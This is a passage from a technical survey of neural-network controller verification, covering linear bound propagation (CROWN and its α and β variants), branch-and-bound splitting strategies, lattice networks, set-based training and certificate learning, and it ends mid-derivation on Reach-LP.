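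For a ReLU whose input lies in [l, u], with l < 0 < u, CROWN sets the slope of the lower bound to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise. This minimizes the area between the line and the ReLU, but it can loosen the bound on the network's output. Take the plant x' = x + π(x) with the controller π(x) = −0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x), whose closed loop is x' = 0.5x. For x in [−1, 1], the rule gives slope 1 for both neurons, and the upper bound on x' is exact, at 0.5. For x in the smaller set [−1, 0.9], the rule gives slope 0 for ReLU(x), and the upper bound rises to 0.9, although the true maximum falls to 0.45.

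### α-CROWN: tuning the slopes

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, treat the slopes as parameters to optimize, a method now known as α-CROWN. The coefficients a and c depend on the slopes α, so the best lower bound is

max over 0 ≤ α ≤ 1 of [ min over x in X of a(α)·x + c(α) ],

where X is the starting set. The inner minimum has the closed form given above. For the outer maximum, the verifier uses gradient steps and moves any slope that leaves [0, 1] back to the nearest end.

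In the example with x in [−1, 0.9], the upper bound on x' is 0.9 − 0.45α, where α is the slope for ReLU(x). Gradient descent starts at α = 0 and moves towards α = 1, where the bound is exact. If it stops halfway, at α = 0.5, the bound is 0.675, which is loose but valid because every slope from 0 to 1 is sound. The unconverged slopes in Sosnin and Tsay's test also gave loose but valid bounds.

If the neuron ranges stay fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as a linear program that uses the full triangle for every neuron. α-CROWN can give a tighter bound than that program because it computes the ranges from CROWN bounds, which depend on the slopes in earlier layers. Gradient steps on those slopes can therefore narrow the ranges and shrink the triangles. A linear program has to keep the ranges fixed, since making them variables would produce products of unknowns.

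### β-CROWN: using the split constraints

Splitting on a neuron, with z ≥ 0 in one case and z < 0 in the other, removes its relaxation error. Each case also rules out part of the starting set, but plain CROWN doesn't use this because it always minimizes over the whole box.

Wang and colleagues add the missing constraint by means of a Lagrange multiplier, a number β ≥ 0 that puts a price on violating it. For the case z ≥ 0,

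min of f(x) over x in X with z ≥ 0  ≥  min of f(x) − βz over all x in X.

At any state that satisfies the constraint, βz is at least zero, so subtracting it cannot raise the value. Dropping the constraint then allows more states, which cannot raise the minimum either. The bound is therefore sound for every β ≥ 0. For the case z < 0, the verifier adds βz instead.

In the case x ≥ 0, the same plant with x in [−1, 1] follows x' = 0.5x + 0.5 ReLU(−x), which is never below zero. With slope 0 for the remaining neuron, CROWN gives x' ≥ 0.5x. The minimum of this bound over the box is −0.5, at x = −1, which the case x ≥ 0 excludes. Subtracting βx changes the lower bound to (0.5 − β)x, whose minimum is −|0.5 − β|. This is −0.3 at β = 0.2 and 0 at β = 0.5, which is exact. Increasing β beyond 0.5 loosens the bound again, but it remains valid.

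In this example the verifier could simply have cut the box at zero, because the neuron's input is the state itself. Deeper in a network, z depends on several state variables at once, and the constraint z ≥ 0 usually cuts the box at an angle. With one multiplier for each split neuron, the general bound is

max over β ≥ 0 of [ min over x in X of (a + Pβ)·x + q·β + c ],

where P and q come out of the backward pass. The pass only has to add or subtract each β when it reaches the neuron concerned, so the computation grows at the same rate as CROWN's. Wang and colleagues prove that with the best α and β, and with fixed neuron ranges, the bound equals that of a linear program that includes all the split constraints.

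The multipliers also let the verifier rule out impossible cases. Suppose one neuron has input x − 0.5 and another has input −x − 0.5. They cannot both be on, but a verifier that splits on both will create a case in which they are. If both multipliers equal β, the two extra terms add up to β, so the lower bound rises without limit as β grows, and the verifier can discard the case. Xu and colleagues prove that branch and bound with CROWN or α-CROWN alone is incomplete, because it can miss such contradictions even after splitting every neuron. Their verifier therefore uses linear programs for cases it can't otherwise resolve, but β-CROWN is complete without them.

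### Branch and bound with two kinds of split

Akinwande and colleagues describe each case by a subset of the starting set and a list of neurons whose sign the verifier has fixed. An input split cuts the subset in two, and a neuron split adds a neuron to the list.

Branch and bound can need far fewer pieces than an even grid because it splits only where the bound is still too loose. With plain interval arithmetic on the one-variable plant, repeated halving needs eight pieces to prove that x' stays below 0.51, while an even grid needs 102 cells. Halving needs so few because almost everything away from x = 1 passes without further splitting.

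| Unsafe set begins at | Equal cells needed | Pieces after halving only where needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 12 | 5 |
| 0.51 | 102 | 8 |
| 0.501 | 1,002 | 11 |

This example is unusually favourable because only one state is difficult. With more state variables, the difficult states can form a curve or surface, which takes many more pieces to cover.

Input splits work well for controllers because a controller usually has few inputs. Cutting each of two state variables into 32 intervals gives 1,024 cells. With six state variables, the same grid has more than a billion cells, so the verifier has to halve cells only where needed. A small colour photograph has 3,072 input values, and halving the range of each one once would give 2³⁰⁷² cells, which is far too many to check. Neuron splits avoid this problem because n unstable neurons give at most 2ⁿ cases, however many inputs the network has, so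 verifiers for image classifiers mostly split on neurons.

When there are few inputs, splitting an input's range also tightens the bounds more per case than fixing the sign of a ReLU. An input split can narrow the ranges of many neurons at once, and it tightens the bounds on the plant's equations, which a ReLU split may leave unchanged. Linear bounds improve more from input splits than interval bounds do. Over an interval of width w, the sine function differs from its chord by at most w²/8, so halving the interval cuts this error limit to a quarter, while the width of an interval bound typically only halves.

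The verifier also has to choose which input to split. The simplest rule is to cut the longest side of the box. Li and colleagues usually cut the side with the largest value of |aᵢ|(uᵢ − ℓᵢ), where aᵢ is the coefficient of input i in the linear bound and uᵢ − ℓᵢ is the length of that side. If a short side has a large coefficient, cutting it can help more than cutting a long side that barely affects the bound. CROWN has already computed the coefficients, so the rule takes almost no extra time.

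In *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices*, Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues (2019) criticize an older rule for choosing where to split the input region. The rule multiplies the length of each side by an upper limit on the network's slope in that direction, but that limit may be very loose, or the network may reach it only in a tiny region. The researchers instead estimate how much each cut would narrow the ranges of the unstable neurons, because those neurons cause the error in the bounds. On a standard set of aircraft collision-avoidance problems, this considerably reduced the number of pieces needed. However, the estimates come from linear programs, which methods like CROWN are designed to avoid.

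BaBSR, a common rule for choosing which neuron to split, scores every unstable neuron with a rough estimate of how much splitting it would improve the bound. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes the neurons with the best scores, tests a split on each with real bound propagation, and keeps the best split. In tests by Wang and colleagues, switching from BaBSR to FSB reduced the average number of cases from about 510,000 to 208,000 and the average time from 226 to 118 seconds.

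### Plant and controller as one computation graph

Linear bound propagation isn't limited to neural networks. Li and colleagues, in their tutorial on using the verifier α,β-CROWN for control, write the plant, the controller and the property to prove as a single computation graph, a chain of elementary operations such as additions, products, sines and ReLUs. The backward pass works through any operation that has a linear upper and lower bound. For a product, one lower bound comes from multiplying out (x − ℓₓ)(y − ℓᵧ) ≥ 0, where ℓₓ and ℓᵧ are the lower limits of x and y:

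xy ≥ ℓᵧx + ℓₓy − ℓₓℓᵧ.

Treating the closed loop as one graph reduces the dependency error, because the backward pass adds the state's direct effect to its effect through the controller before evaluating the bound over the box. This is why linear bounds with slope 1 are exact on the one-variable plant, while interval arithmetic is not.

The tutorial also shows how to prove stability without following the system through time. The usual tool is a Lyapunov function V, which works like an energy: it is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. For a box B, a threshold ρ and a rate κ > 0, the verifier has to show that every state x in B meets at least one of two conditions:

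- V(x) ≥ ρ
- the next state x' is also in B, and V(x') ≤ (1 − κ)V(x).

Any state in B with V(x) < ρ must then lead to another state in B with V below ρ. The same argument applies to every later step, so V keeps shrinking and the system approaches its target. A proof about one time step therefore covers an unlimited horizon, and no wrapping error builds up. But someone must first find a suitable V, often by training a second neural network. Close to the target, V and its decrease both approach zero, which leaves almost no margin for a loose bound. Li and colleagues allow a small tolerance there or exclude a small region around the target.

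Li and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN can bound tens of thousands of cells at once on a GPU. For a simplified two-dimensional quadrotor, a controller trained using the verifier's bounds was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. That result compares two ways of training, so it provides little evidence about how linear bounds compare with exact optimization.

Neuron splits need some changes to work for functions other than the ReLU. A ReLU is linear on both sides of zero, so zero is the sensible place to cut it, but a sine has no such point. In *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) compute good cutting points in advance. For each range on a fine grid, they find the cut that leaves the smallest total area between the upper and lower lines, and store it in a table. This took less than two minutes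 for each ordinary feedforward network they tested. To choose which neuron to split, they estimate the bound after each split using linear bounds saved from the first pass, which connect each neuron directly to the input.

On 100 difficult problems for a network with four layers of 100 sine neurons, the verifier solved 4 without splitting. Splitting at midpoints, with a version of BaBSR to choose the neurons, raised this to 9. Replacing BaBSR with the new rule raised it to 56, and adding the table of cutting points raised it to 60. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing better neurons to split.

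Shi and colleagues also tested a power engineering problem that resembles a closed loop. A network takes electricity demand as input and outputs an operating plan for power plants, and the verifier has to prove that the plan satisfies physical constraints involving sines and products. An attack found a violation in one of the 23 cases, and the verifier proved the other 22. Without splitting, it proved only 16.

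### Stopping early

At any point during branch and bound, the remaining cases and those already proved together cover the whole starting set. The lowest of their lower bounds is therefore a valid lower bound for the original problem. When the verifier halves a case, the old bound still holds for both halves, so the verifier can keep it for any half whose new bound is worse.

In the one-variable example with interval arithmetic, two rounds of halving leave the pieces [−1, 0], [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1], with upper bounds of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75. Even if the splitting stops here, these bounds prove that x' never exceeds 0.75. That is enough if the unsafe set begins at 0.8. If it begins at 0.7, only the last piece needs more work.

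The user can therefore decide how long to wait. In the tutorial's software, the search for tighter bounds stops after 360 seconds by default, and a limit of one iteration gives the plain CROWN bound. Mixed-integer solvers share this advantage, since they also maintain a valid bound while they run. But linear bound propagation gives its first useful answer after a single pass, and each later case takes very little time. On a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, Wang and colleagues found that plain CROWN proved 15.8% of images safe. Branch and bound with an early stop proved 72.7%, in an average of seven seconds per image. The upper limit for any method, based on attacks, was 73.2%.

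### The number of cases

The main objection is that the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of unstable neurons. Forty unstable neurons have about a trillion on/off patterns, and no hardware can check every pattern for a few hundred. Branch and bound is practical only if it can discard most patterns in large groups. Shmuel and Katz explain that verifiers tighten the bounds again after each split to slow the growth of the search. Recent methods also try to choose better splits and learn more from each one.

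A poor early split is especially wasteful because the verifier repeats the extra work in every case below it. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, therefore spend more time on the first few decisions. Their method tries splitting each of several promising neurons, then tries a second split within each resulting case, and chooses the neuron that leads to the most progress. With ten candidates, one decision takes about 60 rounds of bound propagation, so the method returns to a faster rule for deeper splits.

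Davis and colleagues score splits in the verifier Marabou by how many other neurons they stabilize. A split that stabilizes p neurons in one case and q in the other scores pq/(p + q + 1). One that stabilizes nine neurons in one case and one in the other scores about 0.8, while one that stabilizes five in each scores about 2.3. The formula favours balanced splits because an unbalanced split would leave one case almost as hard as the original problem.

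The trial splits can also produce facts that hold in both cases. If a neuron's input is at least 0.1 in one case and at least 0.3 in the other, it is at least 0.1 overall, so the neuron is always on and never needs splitting. Davis and colleagues use this in Marabou but not in α,β-CROWN, where narrower ranges can change the slopes and make a bound looser, as in the example with [−1, 0.9]. Looking ahead increased the number of problems solved by up to 57% across the two verifiers.

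Another approach is to examine where the current bound fails. When a relaxation can't prove a property, it often yields an input at which the relaxed network breaks the property but the real one does not. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) measures each neuron's relaxation error at that input. In its example, one neuron has an input range of [−2, 18] and another has [−4, 4]. At the failing input, the first neuron's error is 1 and the second's is 2, so splitting on the second removes more of the error that is blocking the proof. A rule based on area would choose the first, because its triangle is larger.

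Verifiers can also change the order in which they examine cases. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) aims to improve on the usual order, which is first in, first out. With a better order, a verifier can find a violation much sooner if there is one. If the system is safe, reordering doesn't reduce the work, because the verifier has to prove every case. Other additions to α,β-CROWN do reduce that work. Clip-and-Verify uses linear constraints to trim the input box, and BICCOS adds constraints that tighten the relaxation.

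None of these methods removes the exponential worst case, and splitting sometimes achieves nothing within the time limit. On a sigmoid network with nine layers of 100 neurons, Shi and colleagues proved 62 of 100 images safe both with and without splitting. Attacks succeeded on only 8, which left 30 undecided. They found that the initial bounds on these remaining images were typically too loose for splitting to help, possibly because the network had not been trained to be robust.

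## The case for controllers built or trained to be verified

Exact optimization and branch and bound take the controller as given, but its designer can usually choose its structure and training, and both affect how tight the bounds are. In a robot navigation problem from ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition for tools that verify closed-loop systems, changing the training cut one tool's verification time from 412 seconds to 2.3 seconds. Restricting the structure can remove the exponential growth of computation with network size, as long as the controller has few inputs.

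### Lattice networks

A two-level lattice network builds its output from N linear functions of the state, ℓ₁ to ℓ_N, by taking minima and then a maximum:

u(x) = max over j = 1, …, M of [ min over i in sⱼ of ℓᵢ(x) ].

Each selector set sⱼ lists the linear functions that go into one minimum. A controller with several outputs has one such network per output. ReLUs can compute both operations, since max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a), so a lattice network is a ReLU network wired in a particular way.

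Take a controller that outputs −0.5x but cannot push harder than 0.3 in either direction:

u = max( min(−0.5x, 0.3), −0.3 ).

It has three linear functions and two selector sets. The first set contains −0.5x and 0.3, and the second contains only −0.3.

Upper bounds on u are easy to check. The output exceeds a limit b only if all the functions in some selector set exceed b at the same state. To check whether u can exceed 0.2, the verifier looks for a state where −0.5x > 0.2 and 0.3 > 0.2, and any x below −0.4 satisfies both. To prove that u never exceeds 0.3, it shows that neither selector set has a state where all its functions exceed 0.3. Each of the M checks is a small linear feasibility problem.

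Lower bounds are harder to verify. The output falls below a only if every selector set contains at least one function below a. Even if each of the M sets has only two members, there are 2ᴹ ways to pick one function from each. The verifier can avoid trying them all because every combination is drawn from the same N functions.

### Counting regions instead of combinations

The states where ℓᵢ(x) = a form a hyperplane, which is a line if there are two state variables. The N hyperplanes cut the state space into regions, and within each region every ℓᵢ(x) stays either above or below a. The verifier therefore needs to examine each region only once.

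N functions have 2ᴺ patterns of "above" and "below", but most patterns occur at no state. In two dimensions, the Nth line crosses the earlier ones in at most N − 1 points, so it passes through at most N regions and adds at most N new ones. Sixty-four lines therefore make at most 2,081 regions, although 64 functions have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ patterns. With n inputs, the maximum is

C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n),

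where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k hyperplanes out of N. For a fixed n, this grows as Nⁿ/n!.

To find these regions without trying every pattern, the verifier starts in one region, uses linear programs to determine which hyperplanes form its boundary, crosses them into the neighbouring regions and repeats. Each region takes about N linear programs, so the total time is polynomial too.

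Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, used this enumeration to verify lattice networks against any convex polytope of allowed outputs. They cut the input space wherever two of the linear functions are equal, which takes N(N − 1)/2 hyperplanes per output. Inside a region the order of the functions never changes, so the same function always determines each output, and the whole controller is linear. One linear program per region then checks each face of the polytope. With m outputs, the worst-case time per face is

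O(mⁿ⁺² · n · M · N²ⁿ⁺³ / n!) · LP(mN² + Nₓ, n),

where LP(p, n) is the time for a linear program with p constraints and n unknowns, and Nₓ is the number of constraints on the starting set. With two inputs, the exponent of N is 7, before counting the growth of the linear programs.

They prove a similar result for ordinary networks with one hidden layer. For a fixed number of inputs n, the kinks of k neurons cut the input set into only about kⁿ/n! pieces, not 2ᵏ. Neither result contradicts the NP-completeness of verification for general networks, because that proof uses networks whose number of inputs grows with the size of the problem.

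### Verifiers for lattice controllers

*Fast BATLLNN* (Ferlez, Khedr and Shoukry, 2021) reduces the exponent of N from 2n + 3 to n + 3 by checking only whether each output stays within an interval. The exponent is smaller because this check requires only the N hyperplanes ℓᵢ(x) = a.

The Fast BATLLNN paper compares its verifier with three general ones on 240 lattice networks with two inputs and between 256 and 16,384 neurons. Each problem had a limit of 300 seconds. On four processor cores, Fast BATLLNN solved all 240 problems in 17 seconds, while nnenum, PeregriNN and α,β-CROWN solved 193, 186 and 153. With 24 cores, Fast BATLLNN became slightly slower, but it was still 435 to 1,370 times as fast as the others on average.

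The comparison favours Fast BATLLNN in several ways. Most of the general verifiers could not process the lattice structure, so Ferlez and colleagues converted it into plain layers padded with zero weights. They list no GPU in their hardware, although α,β-CROWN is designed to use one. The general verifiers were also tested on lattice networks with thousands of neurons, whereas Sosnin and Tsay's controllers had only 60. A fairer test would compare a lattice controller with a small conventional one that controls the plant equally well.

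To verify a closed loop, a tool has to include the plant. *Polynomial-Time Reachability for LTI Systems with Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Controllers* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2022) presents L-TLLBox, which does this for linear plants, x' = Ax + Bu. L-TLLBox encloses the current states in a box and finds a tight range for the controller's output by binary search, calling Fast BATLLNN at each step. If the range is narrow enough for the desired accuracy, L-TLLBox adds the range of Ax to the range of Bu. Otherwise, it halves every side of the box and repeats this on the 2ⁿ smaller boxes. Adding the two ranges causes only a small dependency error, because each range of actions is narrow.

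Ferlez and Shoukry compared L-TLLBox with the general tool NNV on 40 closed loops with two state variables, over three time steps, allowing four days per problem on one core. L-TLLBox finished all 40, while NNV finished only the ten smallest, with N = 8, and one of the ten with N = 16. Where both finished, L-TLLBox was between 32 and 5,392 times as fast. In the most extreme case, it took 25 seconds and NNV took about 39 hours. L-TLLBox's final boxes had between 0.08 and 1.42 times the area of NNV's, so its bounds were sometimes much tighter and sometimes looser, perhaps because it encloses the reachable set in a new box after every step.

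### Input dimension and compactness

Polynomial time holds only for a fixed number of inputs. The maximum numbers of regions for a lattice with 64 linear functions and one output are:

| Inputs | Checking an interval | Checking a general polytope |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,081 | 2.0 million |
| 4 | 679,121 | 690 billion |
| 6 | 83 million | 9 × 10¹⁶ |
| 12 | 4.2 trillion | 9 × 10³⁰ |

A quadrotor model typically has twelve state variables, far too many for the general method in the worst case. Exact reachable sets are even harder to compute. Ferlez and Shoukry's time bound for computing one exact step includes a factor of (mN) to the power 2ⁿ⁺¹, so the exponent is 8 for two state variables and 128 for six.

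Fast BATLLNN solved problems with up to 30 inputs, all within 300 seconds on 32 cores, but those tests are probably weak evidence about the worst case. Ferlez and colleagues drew each limit at random from an interval twice as wide as the range of sampled outputs, so the network was certain to violate about half of the limits. A verifier can stop at the first violation. Some of the other problems involved upper bounds, which need only M checks in any dimension. In a second test, with 15 inputs and up to 512 linear functions, Fast BATLLNN ran out of time on some problems, and the number of timeouts generally rose with size.

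Lattice networks can represent every function that a ReLU network can, but they sometimes need far more neurons. For example, the function t(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − 0.5) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. A deep network that applies t ten times in a row needs only 20 neurons and has 1,024 linear pieces, each with a different equation. A lattice network needs a separate linear function for every piece, so N is 1,024. Verification takes polynomial time in the size of the lattice, but the lattice can be exponentially larger than the deep network it replaces.

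Such a jagged control law would be unusual. Lattices can also save neurons, because they store each linear function only once, however many regions use it. Ferlez and colleagues recommend designing controllers as lattices from the start, which avoids converting a deep network. However, their tests measured speed on randomly generated networks, and L-TLLBox's plants were random too, so the results don't indicate how well a lattice trained for a real task would perform.

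### Training on sets

A designer can also keep a conventional network and replace ordinary training, which corrects the controller's action at individual states, with set-based training. This method surrounds each state with a small box of possible sensor errors, passes the whole box through the network, and penalizes the size of the resulting set of actions.

Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, represent these sets as zonotopes. A zonotope is a centre plus several line segments, called generators, each scaled by any factor between −1 and 1. Linear layers transform a zonotope exactly. For an activation function φ on [l, u], the method uses a line with slope (φ(u) − φ(l))/(u − l) and adds a generator to cover the error. For one output with target y, a typical loss is

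½(c − y)² + (η/ε) ln d,

where c is the centre of the computed output set, d is its width, ε is the radius of the input box and η sets the weight of the penalty. Because the whole set takes part in training, each possible output has its own gradient, which pulls it towards the centre.

For x in [−1, 1], the controller u = −0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x) has a true output width of 1. With zonotopes, each neuron adds an error, and the computed width is 1.5. Training can reduce this width in two quite different ways:

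- **Better-placed kinks.** The network −0.5 ReLU(x + 1) + 0.5 computes the same action on this range, but its neuron is always on. The computed width is 1, which is exact.
- **Weaker control.** The network −0.3 ReLU(x) + 0.3 ReLU(−x) has a computed width of only 0.9. But with the plant x' = x + u, the state now shrinks by 30% per step instead of 50%.

Minimising the width penalty alone would favour the weaker controller. The first term of the loss has to prevent this, and the relative weight of the two terms determines how much performance the designer gives up.

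Training against attacks does not have the same effect. On a standard set of colour photographs, a classifier trained with one such method, TRADES, labelled 83% of unaltered images correctly, but a single zonotope pass could not prove robustness for any of them. Koller and colleagues' set-based classifier labelled only 64% correctly, but the same quick check proved robustness for 38%. The TRADES classifier also resisted attacks better, so its bounds were loose even though the network was fairly robust. A slower verifier might have proved robustness for some of its images.

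*Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to controllers that learn by trial and error. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the long-term reward of each action, and the controller learns to choose actions the critic rates highly. A new penalty shrinks the set of actions the controller could take in response to a slightly wrong state measurement.

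Verifiers could prove these controllers safe for measurement errors up to nine times as large as for controllers with standard training. Controllers trained against attacks did well against those attacks, but their guaranteed worst-case reward was no better than with standard training.

### The navigation benchmark

The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) includes a benchmark designed to isolate the effect of training. A robot starts at rest in a small square and must avoid an obstacle for six seconds, then end in a goal region. The controller reads the robot's position, angle and speed and sends a new command every 0.2 seconds, 30 times in all. Both versions of the controller have two hidden layers of 64 neurons, but one had standard training and the other had set-based training. All the tools ran on the same hardware.

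| Tool | Standard controller | Robust controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s, with recursive splitting | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s, 640 boxes | 22 s, 25 boxes |
| JuliaReach | not verified | 7.6 s |
| immrax | no result reported | 33 s, 225 boxes |

The robust controller made CORA about 180 times faster but CROWN-Reach only six times faster. CROWN-Reach needed about 26 times fewer boxes, but it processes boxes in parallel, so its running time doesn't necessarily fall in proportion. The gain may also be largest for CORA because Wendl and colleagues built their training method in CORA, with the same kind of sets. But the gain isn't limited to tools that use zonotopes, since CROWN-Reach uses linear bounds. The figure for immrax is less comparable because that tool assumes the controller updates continuously.

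In their own test on this task, Wendl and colleagues also tried NNV, which verified only the robust controller and took 1,903 seconds. Even for that controller, the choice of verifier changed the time by a factor of almost a thousand. The benchmark contains only one pair of controllers, so the exact ratios may not hold for other tasks.

Set-based training takes longer than standard training. For the navigation task, ten rounds of training took 2.4 seconds with the standard method and 4.4 seconds with sets passed through the controller alone. Passing the sets through the critic as well raised this to 12.4 seconds and used much more memory. The extra time and memory are needed only once per controller, whereas the tighter bounds help with every later check of a new starting set or obstacle.

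### Lost control performance

The strictest version of the method, which penalizes only the controller's output set, produced cautious controllers. On a quadrotor that moves only up and down, the controller climbed more slowly to its target height. Such controllers can do worse than ones with standard training when measurement errors are small or absent, but they have the best guaranteed performance when the errors are large. Wendl and colleagues could recover much of the lost performance by dividing the penalty between the controller's output and the critic's.

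A stronger penalty doesn't always make verification easier. In Koller and colleagues' tests with handwritten digits, a penalty weight of 0.1 raised the average proportion of images proved safe from 89.4% to 94.0%, while accuracy fell from 98.9% to 97.6%. A weight of 0.3 lowered accuracy further, to 96.6%, and the proportion proved safe fell to 88.9%.

For controllers, the loss in performance is less clear. The competition report doesn't compare how quickly or smoothly the two navigation controllers reach the goal. An engineer who needs the fastest possible response may keep the standard controller and wait seven minutes for CORA to verify it. The case for retraining is stronger when the verifier can't finish, as with JuliaReach, or when the engineer has to repeat the proof often.

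### Training a controller together with its proof

Small output sets make a later proof easier. The designer can also pursue the proof directly by training a certificate alongside the controller. A certificate is a function, such as a Lyapunov function, that proves a property of the closed loop if it satisfies certain conditions at every state.

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a common method that alternates between a learner and a verifier. The learner fits the networks to sampled states with a loss that penalizes violations of the conditions. The verifier then searches the full model for a state that violates them, and the learner adds this state to its data. The loop ends when the verifier finds no violation or time runs out.

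But if the conditions hold everywhere and the bounds are merely too loose to prove it, there is no failing state to learn from. Certified training avoids this problem by using the verifier's bound as the loss. Suppose g(x) ≤ 0 must hold in a cell, and the verifier computes an upper bound ḡ on g there. Training then minimizes max(0, ḡ), which is positive whenever the proof fails, even if g never exceeds zero. Li and colleagues point out that the bounds from α,β-CROWN are differentiable with respect to the network's weights, so gradient descent can tighten them. They used this kind of training for their easily verified quadrotor controller.

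Harapanahalli and colleagues train a controller together with a contraction metric, a distance measure under which any two trajectories move closer together. They compute the bounds needed to verify contraction with linear bound propagation and interval analysis, to avoid the poor scaling of exact verification. Contraction can help a system follow a moving target, whereas a Lyapunov function typically concerns a single target state.

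*Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) explains that training may stop at a poor solution because optimizing a controller and its certificate together is a nonconvex problem. The paper therefore uses training only to propose controllers. A separate test afterwards provides the guarantee, which is valid regardless of how the training went.

The number of state variables also limits this approach. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) uses bounds during training so that certificates for systems subject to random disturbances satisfy their conditions over the whole domain. It found valid certificates for a family of test systems with three to five dimensions, while an earlier method that trained first and verified afterwards found none, but it could not scale beyond five dimensions. For larger systems made of connected parts, *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates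 for Interconnected Systems* (2026) trains a separate controller and certificate for each part, which keeps each network small.

*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) instead postpones part of the proof until the system is running. A monitor predicts the region the system is about to enter and verifies the certificate only there. This greatly reduces the set of states to check at any one time, but it no longer guarantees before the system is switched on that every permitted starting state is safe.

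## Does a tighter relaxation or more splitting give more for the same computing time?

A verifier can use extra time to tighten the relaxation on each cell or to split the set into more cells. In a test on a plant with two state variables, computing linear bounds on 16 cells was about 160 times as fast as solving one semidefinite relaxation over the whole set, and gave a sixth of the error. This result probably doesn't hold for plants with many state variables, because the number of cells needed for a given error grows exponentially with the dimension.

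### Cells needed for a given error

Take a box of states with n sides of length 1 and cut it into cells of width h, which makes h⁻ⁿ cells. Suppose the error of the bound on each cell is at most Ch, for some constant C. An error of ε then requires cells of width ε/C, and their number is

N = (C/ε)ⁿ.

Interval arithmetic behaves this way. On the one-variable plant x' = x + u, cutting [−1, 1] into N cells left an error of 1/N. Linear bounds do better on smooth functions, because a smooth curve departs from its chord by an amount proportional to h². If the error is at most Ch², the cells can have a width of √(ε/C), and

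N = (C/ε)^(n/2).

Neither formula applies to ReLU networks. Linear bounds have no relaxation error on a cell where every neuron is stable, whatever the cell's size. On a cell that a kink crosses, the gap between the ReLU and the upper edge of its triangle relaxation can reach a quarter of the neuron's input range, so the error shrinks only in proportion to h. The verifier therefore needs to split only the cells that a kink crosses, but it has to make them as small as it would with interval arithmetic.

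A kink is a surface with n − 1 dimensions, so it crosses about h^−(n−1) cells. The number of small cells therefore grows as the number of kinks times (1/ε)^(n−1). With one state variable, a kink is a single point, and halving the error takes one more cut. In deep networks, loose ranges can also make a neuron look unstable on neighbouring cells, which raises the count but not its rate of growth.

Halving the error multiplies the number of cells by these factors:

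| State variables | Intervals | Linear bounds, smooth functions | Linear bounds, ReLU kinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 6 | 64 | 8 | 32 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 64 | 2,048 |

The last column is a worst case in which every kink needs refinement. Kinks far from the unsafe set usually need none, and splitting neurons can also remove the error at a kink without small cells. But the plant's own equations are often smooth and nonlinear, which adds an error proportional to h² even on cells that no kink crosses.

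### Clusters around the worst state

In a safe system, the cells that branch and bound has to keep splitting tend to collect around the state that comes closest to violating the property. Global optimization researchers, who use branch and bound to find a function's lowest value, call this the cluster effect.

Suppose this worst state lies inside the set and has almost no safety margin, and that the margin grows as μd² with the distance d from it. A cell stays inconclusive while its error exceeds the margin. If the error is Ch, the inconclusive cells extend to a distance of √(Ch/μ), and there are about (C/(μh))^(n/2) of them, a number that rises as the cells get smaller. If the error is Ch², they extend only to h√(C/μ), and there are about (C/μ)^(n/2) of them at every width, so each round of halving adds the same amount of work.

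*Quasi Branch and Bound for Smooth Global Optimization* (Dym, 2020) states the result in terms of convergence order, the power of the cell's radius at which the error shrinks. The work generally grows as a power of 1/ε with order one but only as log(1/ε) with order two, although the constant in front of the logarithm can be very large. The search needs at least order one to finish, according to *Convex Relaxations for Global Optimization Under Uncertainty Described by Continuous Random Variables* (2017).

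A tighter relaxation reduces the constant C. Halving C divides the size of the cluster by 4 with four state variables and by 64 with twelve, so tightening helps more as the number of state variables grows, which is also when splitting takes more computation.

On general smooth functions, though, a tighter convex relaxation can only lower C. *A Cubic Underestimator for Deterministic Global Optimization* (Kumar and Bajaj, 2026) explains that even the tightest convex relaxation has order two, which simple tangents and chords already reach. Kumar and Bajaj obtain order three with a nonconvex bound whose lowest value over a box is always at a corner. On 130 test problems, their method needed fewer cases and less processor time than two methods of order two. But a box with twelve variables has 4,096 corners, and the method relies on second derivatives, which a ReLU network doesn't have at its kinks.

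Clusters don't always form. On the one-variable plant, the worst state is at the end of the interval and the margin grows in proportion to the distance from it. This is why interval arithmetic needed so few pieces there, even though its order is one.

Lyapunov proofs are much harder in this respect because their margin vanishes at the target state. Suppose again that the margin grows as μd² outside a small excluded region. With bounds of order two, cell width can be proportional to d, so halving the radius of the excluded region adds only a fixed number of cells. With bounds of order one, the width must be proportional to d², so halving the radius multiplies the number of cells by 2ⁿ, or 64 for a quadrotor model with six state variables.

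### Reach-LP and Reach-SDP on a double integrator

*Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) compared a tighter relaxation with more splitting on the double integrator with a ten-neuron controller. The tighter relaxation was Reach-SDP, which solves semidefinite programs. The other was the paper's own method, Reach-LP, which takes less computing time.

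Reach-LP starts with CROWN, which bounds the controller between two linear functions of the state:

Px + p ≤ π(x) ≤ Qx + q.

For a linear plant with a single control action, coordinate i of the next state is Aᵢx + Bᵢu. To bound it from above, Reach-LP replaces u with the upper function if Bᵢ is positive and with the lower function if Bᵢ is negative. In the positive case this gives

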